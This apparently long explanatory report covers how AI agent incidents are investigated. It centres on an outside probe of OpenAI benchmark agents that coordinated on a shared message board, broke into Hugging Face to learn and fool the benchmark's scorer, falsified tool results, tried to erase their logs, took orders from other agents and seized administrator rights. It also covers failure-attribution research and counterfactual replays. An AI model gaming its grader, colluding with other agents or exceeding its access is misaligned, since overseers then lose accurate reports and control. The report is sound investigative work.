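OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The benchmark's makers estimate that about 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which they did not intend. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but from July 8 some of them left messages for each other in a store of software packages that they all used. About 1,200 agents took part, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

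About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the unedited chain of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It took no payment from OpenAI but received about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for the analysis.

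### Finding out how much was missing

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. The team began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during the visit. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a sensible way to find agents that may have been involved, but it doesn't show how many others were, and the team reported that it could not draw confident conclusions.

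On a second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the team could trace only three of these. OpenAI did the same with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

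OpenAI then assembled nearly 1,200 transcripts by taking every run of ExploitGym by the two models from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's location. It invited the team back for August 15 and 16. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the probable author of six others. They estimate that the final set of transcripts covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

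The extra transcripts changed the findings. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said the team already knew that agents sent each other orders such as "hold" and "veto". The team learned only on the third visit that these orders had real effects and were not "some sort of weird play-acting", and that agents had falsified tool results. Randomly sampling one record and looking for the matching entries in another had exposed the gap. An investigator of a much smaller incident could run the same simple test, for instance by checking a sample of database commands against an agent's transcript.

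The transcripts also gave approximate times for the start and end of a run but none for individual actions, so it was hard to tell which event could have caused another. The team estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in a web server's reply. To test the method, the team hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and estimates are poorest where known times are sparse.

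Some of the history was lost because the container in which an agent worked occasionally reset, which wiped recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. The team estimated that resets removed 3–4% of what these agents did after they found the board. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned coming across messages that it had evidently written but had no memory of sending.

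OpenAI had also destroyed evidence while fixing a fault. In late June, agents used an earlier message board in the same store. Their traffic caused an outage on July 4, and on July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which OpenAI says erased every message. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before that date. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, took OpenAI's report to mean that the engineers who made the repair did not know the board existed. The shop could make the same mistake by restoring its database and restarting the agent before anyone copies the logs.

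### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks.

Part of the evidence is the agents' written reasoning. The team selected 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and had an AI model label every reason in their transcripts, so one agent could have several.

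| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI model also labeled each agent with one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. The team did not have time to check these labels carefully. It notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of another run to see how the scorer had treated it.

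The labels alone would be weak evidence that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than steal answers. The sequence of events is stronger evidence, because an attempt to fool a scorer explains most of the agents' behaviour and theft would explain little of it. Within hours of the first message on the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so they had little use for stolen answers. They held back from relying on these flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents then spent days on ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and the attack grew out of that work.

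The distinction affects what to fix. Eliminating the impossible tasks might have removed the main reason for the attack, since the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task they could not solve. Better protection for the answers would have left that reason in place.

The chain of thought can also help show whether a model misunderstood what it was allowed to do or understood and went ahead, a question that remains open in the EchoLeak case. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The team scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts and found frequent remarks of this kind, and no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. In the terms of Ezell and colleagues, this points to an error of decision rather than understanding. However, the sample was small, and a model's stated reasoning can differ from what produced its behaviour.

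### Falsified results in the transcripts

Agents had deliberately falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%. These transcripts may show a command that never ran, or output that the command did not produce. In every case where the team saw a reason for the tampering, it was aimed at the automated scorer and not a human reader. But the investigators had to rely on the same altered transcripts.

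All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. The output made no sense for the command, and the agent wrote in its reasoning that it would try to falsify the output and, afterwards, that it had succeeded. The true number is probably higher, because the AI model that searched for such cases missed at least one that the team knew about, and a more careful forgery would be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues doubt that there was any large-scale deception of this kind, because they would then expect to see some moderately ambitious attempts as well. This argument is fair, but it depends on how thorough the search was.

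Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their history. They changed some logs in their own workspace, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism, and the team found no successful change to an earlier entry up to July 13.

The investigators are less sure that the message board record is intact. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over a group of machines that included the one running it, and could probably have deleted or edited messages. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely, since agents had little reason to make them, but could not check this against transcripts because they had none from those last days.

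An investigator therefore needs a log that the agent cannot write to. At OpenAI, the separate recording seems to have protected the history that the agents tried to erase. It did not keep false results out of the transcripts, because a secure log also preserves results that were altered before they reached it. To detect such alterations, an investigator needs a second record, kept by a party or system that the agent acted on.

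Hugging Face had such records. It reported cutting the agents off on July 13, which matches the transcripts. For some technical details of the break-in, Wijk and colleagues relied on the timelines that Hugging Face and OpenAI had published. The shop could compare its agent's transcript with the database server's log, which would contain the delete command, the credential and the time. Such comparisons also catch unintentional errors. For example, the records of the shop's network provider would contradict what the migration tool reported about a stale copy.

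The investigators were also lucky that the agents left their chain of thought unaltered, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. If the agents had disguised their reasoning too, the false results would have been much harder to recognise.

### An implicated model as analyst

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

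The team caught several errors, some only after a while. One analyst agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a subtler failure, the analyst's write-up did not make clear that an agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. When the team had a second analyst agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, though they did not find either analyst lying.

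This bias threatens some findings more than others. People can check whether messages were traced to the right authors by looking up a sample. The finding that agents very rarely tried to deceive humans is more vulnerable, because it depends on the analyst recognising deception and calling it that, which the analyst had failed to do. The team also reports that only three to six agents considered alerting a person to what was happening, and that none did. A charitable analyst would have little reason to overlook such cases, so that finding is somewhat more reliable.

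Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the method was "completely not robust" to an analyst that deliberately withheld the most worrying material. The authors believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have covered this much material in the time available without AI. Researchers have separately tested how often AI analysts are right in general, using failures with known causes. In an incident like this one, using a model from another developer and having people read a random sample in full would at least reduce the risk of a shared bias.

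### What the investigators could not test

The team never had access to HPIM, the model behind about 95% of the agents. After the incident OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and told the team that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI may have had good security reasons, but the restriction ruled out replays on HPIM. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but replays on it would have tested a different model.

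As a result, the investigators could describe what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but could not measure how much any one condition had contributed. It is still unclear whether the agents behaved this way because their tasks were about hacking or because many of the tasks were impossible. Cotra thinks that impossibility mattered more. The team found no particular evidence that the subject of the tasks caused the behavior, and OpenAI has described an agent that also broke out of its restrictions during a biology task for which it lacked a working tool. But Cotra acknowledged that answering the question would require rerunning the whole setup with different impossible tasks.

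Training was outside the investigation's scope, so the team could not follow up when an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain how readily they took assignments from strangers on the board. According to Cotra, OpenAI's own report says that training had rewarded some of the behaviours involved, including certain attempts to break out of the test environment. No outsider has checked this, so the evidence for any root cause in the weights comes only from the developer.

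### Objections to the scope and the redactions

OpenAI chose the investigation period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the team. The questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The dates excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the days after July 13 when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

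Critics objected that the report's scope left out the most alarming events. Some said the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could remove text from it and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Patel pointed out that outsiders had investigated only a middle part of an episode that lasted about three months, and only because another company had been attacked.

OpenAI published a broader report of its own on the same day. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the outside investigation but complains that OpenAI's report mostly left the important questions unanswered. He finds little self-examination in it, especially about how the company makes decisions and how seriously it takes safety.

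Wijk and colleagues disclose most of these limits. They list the excluded subjects and say that they did not verify OpenAI's report. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. It allowed them to publish thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, whereas their private report to the company contained more than a hundred, so many of the published excerpts are paraphrases. They say that, except where the text states otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

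They also admit that, while writing, they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and they credit OpenAI with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and expanding the data when they asked. METR has separately proposed terms for such investigations.

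Readers cannot check the authors' claim that the redactions were harmless, although the marked ones mostly concern details such as the size of the agents' budgets, which have little bearing on motive. The choice of dates is a more serious restriction. The team's finding that no agent managed to rewrite its history covers only the period up to July 13, and the agents gained their widest access to OpenAI's systems over the next six days.

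## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once investigators have a record they can trust, they have to find where the run went wrong. A transcript may have hundreds or thousands of steps, nearly all of them harmless. Failure attribution means identifying the step that turned the run towards failure and the component that took it. The component is usually one agent in a multi-agent system, but in a single-agent system it may be a part of the scaffold, such as the planner. Few people have time to read whole transcripts, so researchers have measured how well AI models can attribute failures.

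### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that much of the later work uses. Take a failed run and pick a step *t*. Replace the agent's action at *t* with a correct one, and let the run continue from there. The decisive step, *t\**, is the earliest step for which this replacement turns failure into success:

*t\** = min { *t* : the run succeeds after a correction at step *t* }

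The responsible agent is the one that acted at *t\**. This is the but-for test applied to single steps, and the earliest step is used when several pass.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to refund every customer it overcharged in March:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the notice about the pricing fault | Prices were wrong from March 3 to March 9 |
| 2 | Writes a plan | The plan gives the dates as March 3 to March 19 |
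| 3 | Searches for orders between those dates | 412 orders |
| 4 | Sends the refunds to the payment service | Error: too many refunds in one request |
| 5 | Sends them again in smaller batches | Accepted |
| 6 | Reports that the job is done | |

The only error message appears at step 4, and it is unrelated to the loss. If the payment service had accepted the first request, the shop would still have refunded customers it never overcharged. Correcting the search at step 3 or the list of refunds at step 4 would also have made the run succeed, but step 2 is decisive because it comes earlier. To find it, an investigator has to notice one wrong digit in a plan that every later step follows.

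*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind from a benchmark. At step 12, a web-browsing agent correctly retrieved a table of film rankings. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and left out the film *Demon Slayer*. The wrong total, five shared films instead of six, appeared only at step 19.

### The 2025 starting point

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from hand-designed teams. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The researchers then tried three ways of getting a language model to identify both. They gave it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time and asked whether the error had occurred yet, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining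 log contained the error. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

Other researchers classify failures by type instead of by the step where they occur. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Expert annotators refined the definitions over several rounds and reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This high agreement shows that trained people can apply the labels consistently, but not that a label names the cause. For example, two investigators can agree that an agent failed to check its work and still not know whether the model or its instructions caused the failure.

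### What raised the scores

DeFA, a method that Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, has the highest like-for-like scores. They ran it against seven other methods, including the three from 2025, on the same three recent models. They also used text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. These are some of the accuracies with one of the models, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
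|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

Newer models have helped somewhat. With them, repeated halving does better than any of the three prompting methods did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But a newer model that reads the whole log at once still finds the exact step in fewer than one case in five. *FALAT* (2026), which introduces another structured search method, also reports that larger models alone do not reliably solve the problem. Deng and colleagues did not test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might do better.

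The larger gain came from the procedure. DeFA first has a model map which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and whether later steps adopted or corrected it, and then chooses one of the listed steps. In the refund case, the map would connect the search at step 3 to the dates in the plan, and the plan to the notice that contradicts it. When Deng and colleagues removed the information on how errors spread but kept the list of suspicious steps, exact accuracy fell.

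DeFA's advantage largely disappears if the answer only has to be within three steps of the correct one. By that measure, DeFA and the simplest method are nearly level on Who&When, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simplest method led 72.8% to 69.0%. Many Who&When runs have ten steps or fewer, so a window of three steps on either side covers much of the run. Still, an investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps may gain little from DeFA.

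Fuller records also improve accuracy. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the Who&When logs for containing what agents wrote but not the inputs they received. It estimates that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs. Its own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, settings and a working copy of each system. Removing the inputs and settings cut one AI investigator's accuracy from 30% to 17% in identifying the faulty step and from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The investigator had the correct answer to the task in these tests, and without it step accuracy was 26.1%.

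Another approach is to train a model for the task. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a small model and its scaffold together in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* On TraceElephant, the model named the right agent in 70.8% of cases, compared with 56.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it found the right step in only 28.9%, slightly less often than DeepSeek did.

Automated investigators make mistakes both in noticing errors and in ranking them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined cases where one such system failed to identify the step where a run went wrong. In 42.1% of these cases, the system never flagged that step as an error, and in 40.1% it considered the step when making its final choice but picked a different one.

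### How good are the answer keys?

All these percentages measure agreement with labels that are themselves imperfect. On TraceElephant, annotators working independently reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. They settled uncertain cases by discussion.

Researchers also disagree about how to define the step where a run failed. Chen and colleagues choose the point where failure became inevitable, taking account of each agent's role. Suppose a second agent had to check the refund dates before payment and missed the mistake. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the failure is still the plan at step 2, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Both answers are useful, since one can lead to a better planner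 and the other to a better checker, but a tool that gives one will score zero against an answer key that uses the other.

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents handling simulated airline and retail customers. After each change an agent made to the database, they checked whether the task could still succeed. An action made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the rest, the agent gave up or stopped while the goal was still attainable, and the point where it gave up was labeled the decisive step by convention.

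Under that convention, a method can score well without reading the run. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every method they tested on those sets. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, rules based only on position did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best such rule.

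Only some published results hold up after this correction. On the hand-designed part of Who&When, Zhang and colleagues reported a best step accuracy of 8.8%, below the 12% from always naming the last step. On the automatically assembled part, the best published method they found reached 51.6%, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. Deng and colleagues' gains on Who&When are also too large for a position rule to explain.

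Who&When Pro avoids some of these problems by planting the errors. It replayed the start of each successful run exactly, inserted a mistake and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, Who&When Pro kept only the runs that the mistake caused to fail. The cause of failure is therefore known for the 12,326 resulting runs, whereas the annotators of Who&When had to imagine what a correction would have done.

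Planted errors are probably easier to find, which may be why even simple prompts score about 70% on Who&When Pro. Each run in that benchmark has one mistake in otherwise sound work. Natural failures are messier. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 annotated transcripts that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81.1% of transcripts contained more than one marked error, and the average was about four. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) adds that planting errors skews the mix of failures, because a model has to judge which mistakes fit the run. An investigator should therefore expect results on a real incident to be closer to the Who&When figures than to the 80%.

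### Comparing models on one scaffold

Researchers attribute faults one run at a time. To learn whether a recurring fault comes from the model or the scaffold, they can run several models on the same scaffold and compare the faults. A fault that appears with only some models suggests a problem in their weights, while one that appears equally with all of them suggests a problem in something they share, such as the scaffold.

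*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to agents that investigate failures in cloud services. The benchmark, OpenRCA, has 335 failures from telecom, banking and online-market systems. In its standard scaffold, a controller agent decides what to look for and an executor agent writes code to search the data. Five models, varying in price and capability, each attempted every case, for 1,675 runs in total. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully identified the cause in 12.5% of cases, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, in 3.9%.

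The researchers used Claude Code to sort the faults into 12 types with yes-or-no questions, and checked every classification themselves. Some of the rates were:

| Fault | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the data | 66.9% | 79.5% |
| Leaving relevant data unexamined | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Taking a symptom for the cause | 34.2% | 45.4% |
| Writing code that fails | 1.8% | 65.5% |

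Kim and colleagues concluded that the two most common faults originate in the shared "architecture", because both were frequent with every model. The workshop version of their paper uses the word "framework" instead and explains that it means the software that coordinates the agents, not the model.

They then tried to repair the agent by rewriting the controller's prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 in two ways. One version required explicit hypotheses about each kind of data, and the other described the common faults. Requiring hypotheses made the agent look at more of the data, but with both prompts it misinterpreted what it found about as often as before. Changing how the agents communicated worked better. Originally, the controller saw only a summary of the executor's work. When the executor also returned its code and full output, and received more context itself, communication faults fell by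 about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one Kim and colleagues draw. The successful repair shows that the scaffold contributed to the communication faults, but not that it caused the agents to misinterpret data, which was the most common fault and the main basis for their claim. They propose adding a module to check interpretations, but did not test one. Besides sharing a scaffold, the models all faced the same difficult data, and similar training may have given them similar weaknesses. Kim and colleagues themselves call the misinterpretations a "structural property of the generation process", which sounds more like a fault of language models than of this scaffold.

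The communication faults also show that the comparison can mislead in the other direction. The executor's code failed to match the controller's instruction in 25.5% of steps with GPT-5 mini and 0.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the scaffold removed much of the problem, but an investigator who saw only the difference between the models would suspect GPT-5 mini's weights. The fault required both a scaffold that omitted information and a model that performed poorly without it.

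A stronger design would vary the scaffold as well as the model, as Qu and colleagues did in their tests of overeager coding agents. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried their fault types on other frameworks. The improvement in diagnosis was also small. On the roughly 41 banking cases, fully correct answers rose from 0 to 2 for GPT-5 mini and from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

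Comparing models involves far more transcripts than people can read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times on the same scaffold. Staff first read a sample of failed runs and noted anything odd. They then measured how common each oddity was, using message counts, keyword searches and another language model that labelled individual messages.

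The most important finding was that about 30% of the transcripts from a model called B4 were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The length could have passed for persistence. The model typically entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, and the results table recorded these runs as failures to solve the exercise. The model had not attempted the exercise, so looking for the decisive step in such a run would be a mistake.

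The models all used the same scaffold but failed in different ways. One alternated between approaches, another fell into repetitive loops, and several wrote long messages of resignation and stopped using their tools. This suggests that the weights matter, but the institute notes that a different system prompt might have kept some models working.

The institute calls its scanning method rudimentary. The labelling model received one message at a time, without the tool calls or the reasoning, and covered only some of the transcripts. For readability, the institute treats the labels as accurate in its published results. The evidence for the refusals is stronger, because a keyword search can count an exact sentence.

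### AI models as incident investigators

In the Hugging Face case, AI analysts did most of the reading, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the result a "slop-vestigation". *How good are slop-vestigators?*, a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, tests how well models do such work on another incident, in which OpenAI agents had communicated through an obscure German wiki. Human researchers had published a report on that incident along with the wiki's logs. The study took 38 findings from the report that a reader could in principle recover from the logs. It gave the logs to twelve models and asked each to work out what had happened and why, in at most 3,000 words.

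Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, graded the answers. Coverage of the 38 findings made up 70% of the score, and how well the summary conveyed the main story made up the other 30%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5%, although in all three of its two-hour runs the weaker Opus 4.8 took over partway through after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had analysed the Hugging Face transcripts, scored 48.6% with two hours and 29% with ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%.

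These scores partly reflect the length limit. The relevant part of the human report has about 5,000 words of prose, and with a 5,000-word limit, the models' scores rose by 3 percentage points on average and by 6 for Astra. The researchers wrote in the comments that a higher limit might have been better, but defended testing whether a model can pick out what matters. The check on the grader was also weak. The grader came within 0.1 of the researchers' own scores on 26 of 30 findings, but they had seen the grader's scores first and adjusted them where they disagreed.

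A more basic limitation is that the coverage score measures overlap with the human report. It gives no credit for true findings that the humans missed, and it does not count false claims. A report with half of the important facts and no errors would give an investigator a good start, but adding several convincing false claims could make it harmful.

OpenAI's models were less likely than others to trace the agents to an AI company's internal systems. They were also reluctant to do so when the researchers changed the names in the logs to make the agents appear to be Anthropic's, so protecting their maker may not explain the pattern. The researchers found no statistically significant bias towards either company and put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. A commenter suggested that Astra might have recognised its own writing style despite the changed names, which the researchers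 considered fairly unlikely but did not test.

Another commenter objected that the benchmark supplies a fixed set of data. In the Hugging Face investigation, much of the difficulty was in discovering that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, asking OpenAI for more, and deciding how far to trust them. The benchmark doesn't require a model to do any of this. The authors agreed that they had not tried to measure these skills, and guessed from their experience with coding agents that models are not good at asking for more information. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do at the start of an investigation, when nobody yet knows what is missing from the record.

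### What a located step leaves open

The shop does not need these tools to find its decisive step. A perfect attribution method would identify the delete command and the agent that issued it, and the shop already knew both.

The definition assigns responsibility to whoever acted at the decisive step, so a false error message or an excessive credential can't count as the cause. Some researchers also remove runs with such causes from their data. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded runs that failed only because a service timed out, on the grounds that the fault lay in the environment and was trivial to identify. That is reasonable when testing a tool for finding agents' mistakes, but someone investigating an incident can't rule out the environment in advance.

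Classifying the mistake is harder than finding it. On Who&When Pro, DeFA located the right step in up to 80.3% of runs but chose the right type of error in at most 41.0%. Even a correct type, such as "misread a tool result", would leave the shop with several possible explanations for the deletion, including the wording of the error message and the model's training. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change one suspected cause just before the delete command and see how often the agent still issues the command.

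## Testing causes by replaying an edited incident

The shop's investigator has four suspects for one delete command: the vague request, the false error message, the broad credential and the model. To find out how much one of them mattered, the investigator can replay the incident with only that one changed:

1. Choose a point in the transcript before the harmful action, and decide what will count as harm.
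2. Run the agent from that point many times with nothing changed. The share of runs that end in harm is the baseline rate.
3. Change one element of the transcript or setup. This is the counterfactual edit.
4. Run the agent from the same point as many times again.
5. Compare the two rates.

The replays use copies of the databases, so a delete command destroys no real data. The investigator should count attempts to delete the live database separately from successful deletions. If the edit gives the agent a narrower credential, the agent might try just as often and fail every time. The edit would then protect the data without changing the agent's behaviour.

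This method requires access to the model that misbehaved. Anthropic had that access when it replayed the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not.

Where the replay should start depends on which cause is being tested. To test the error message, the investigator can keep everything up to the failed migration, replace the message with "connection lost" and let the agent continue. To test the request, the investigator has to start from the request itself, because the agent wrote everything after it in response to the old wording, and that text may still reflect the old wording after the request is changed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They chose cases where the model followed the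 hint without mentioning it, moved the opening of its reasoning to the same question without the hint, and let the model finish. The model still tended towards the hinted answer, and the tendency grew as it received more of the old reasoning. An investigator who reworded the shop's request but kept the agent's later steps would probably underestimate how much the wording mattered.

### Why the result is a rate

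Suppose the agent tries to delete the live database in 60 of 100 replays with the original request, and in 15 of 100 with a request that names the test copy. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are roughly 50–69% and 9–23%, so the wording clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

An edited incident may still lead to harm even if none occurs in the replays. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. If an edit leads to no deletions in 100 replays, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3%.

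In practice, a model's output still varies at temperature zero, even though the software always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which an open model answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

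The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together as a batch, and its routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that token.

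Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a set of requests took 42 seconds with the change, up from 26. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), such routines have begun to appear in serving software, but the type and number of chips and the precision of the arithmetic also affect a model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines differences caused by reusing stored intermediate results, which can occur even when the server handles one request at a time. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. In November, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still described identical prompts producing different text at temperature zero.

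One different word in an agent's output can lead to a different tool call. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) separate this source of variation from those that no model setting can control, such as a changed web page, an edited database row or a timeout. They suggest keeping these external conditions fixed with snapshots, simulated tools or recorded tool results. Because the agent's wording can still vary, an investigator should replay the incident several times at its original temperature and count the outcomes. Alternating baseline and edited runs on the same servers also helps, so that any change in load or software affects both.

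### From two rates to the probability of a cause

The two rates describe replays in general, but the shop wants to know about one deletion. It needs the probability that a clear request would have prevented the loss, given that the request was ambiguous and the agent deleted the database. The computer scientist Judea Pearl called this the probability of necessity (PN), which expresses the but-for test as a probability.

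Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how far two rates can answer the question. Let *y* stand for the harm, *x* for the ambiguous request and *x′* for the clear one. Then:

PN ≥ (P(*y*|*x*) − P(*y*|*x′*)) / P(*y*|*x*)

For the shop, this gives (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75. Imagine 100 runs, each with a fixed outcome for either wording. Sixty end in deletion with the ambiguous request and 15 with the clear one, so at most 15 of the 60 would have ended in deletion with either wording. At least 45 of the 60, or 75%, depended on the wording.

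The true figure could be higher, because the 15 deletions under the clear request might all come from the 40 runs that would have been harmless under the ambiguous one. In that case, all 60 deletions under the ambiguous request would have depended on the wording. PN therefore lies between 0.75 and 1. It equals 0.75 exactly if the clear request never causes a deletion that the ambiguous one would have avoided, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. No number of replays can prove monotonicity, because nobody can observe the same run with both requests. Giving each run a fixed outcome is also slightly artificial, because the software draws tokens at random. If the imagined run with the clear request gets fresh random draws, PN is that run's chance of being harmless, 85%, which is within the range.

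The lower bound itself assumes exogeneity, meaning that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. Replays satisfy it if the investigator changes only the wording. Ordinary logs often don't, because engineers who write vague requests may also give agents riskier jobs.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk, which corresponds to a PN above 0.5. The ambiguous request quadrupled the risk, which gives a lower bound of 0.75 on PN. That is also above the ATSB's threshold of 66%. But with 100 replays of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the bound runs from about 0.59 to 0.85, so the shop would need more replays to be confident of meeting the ATSB's threshold.

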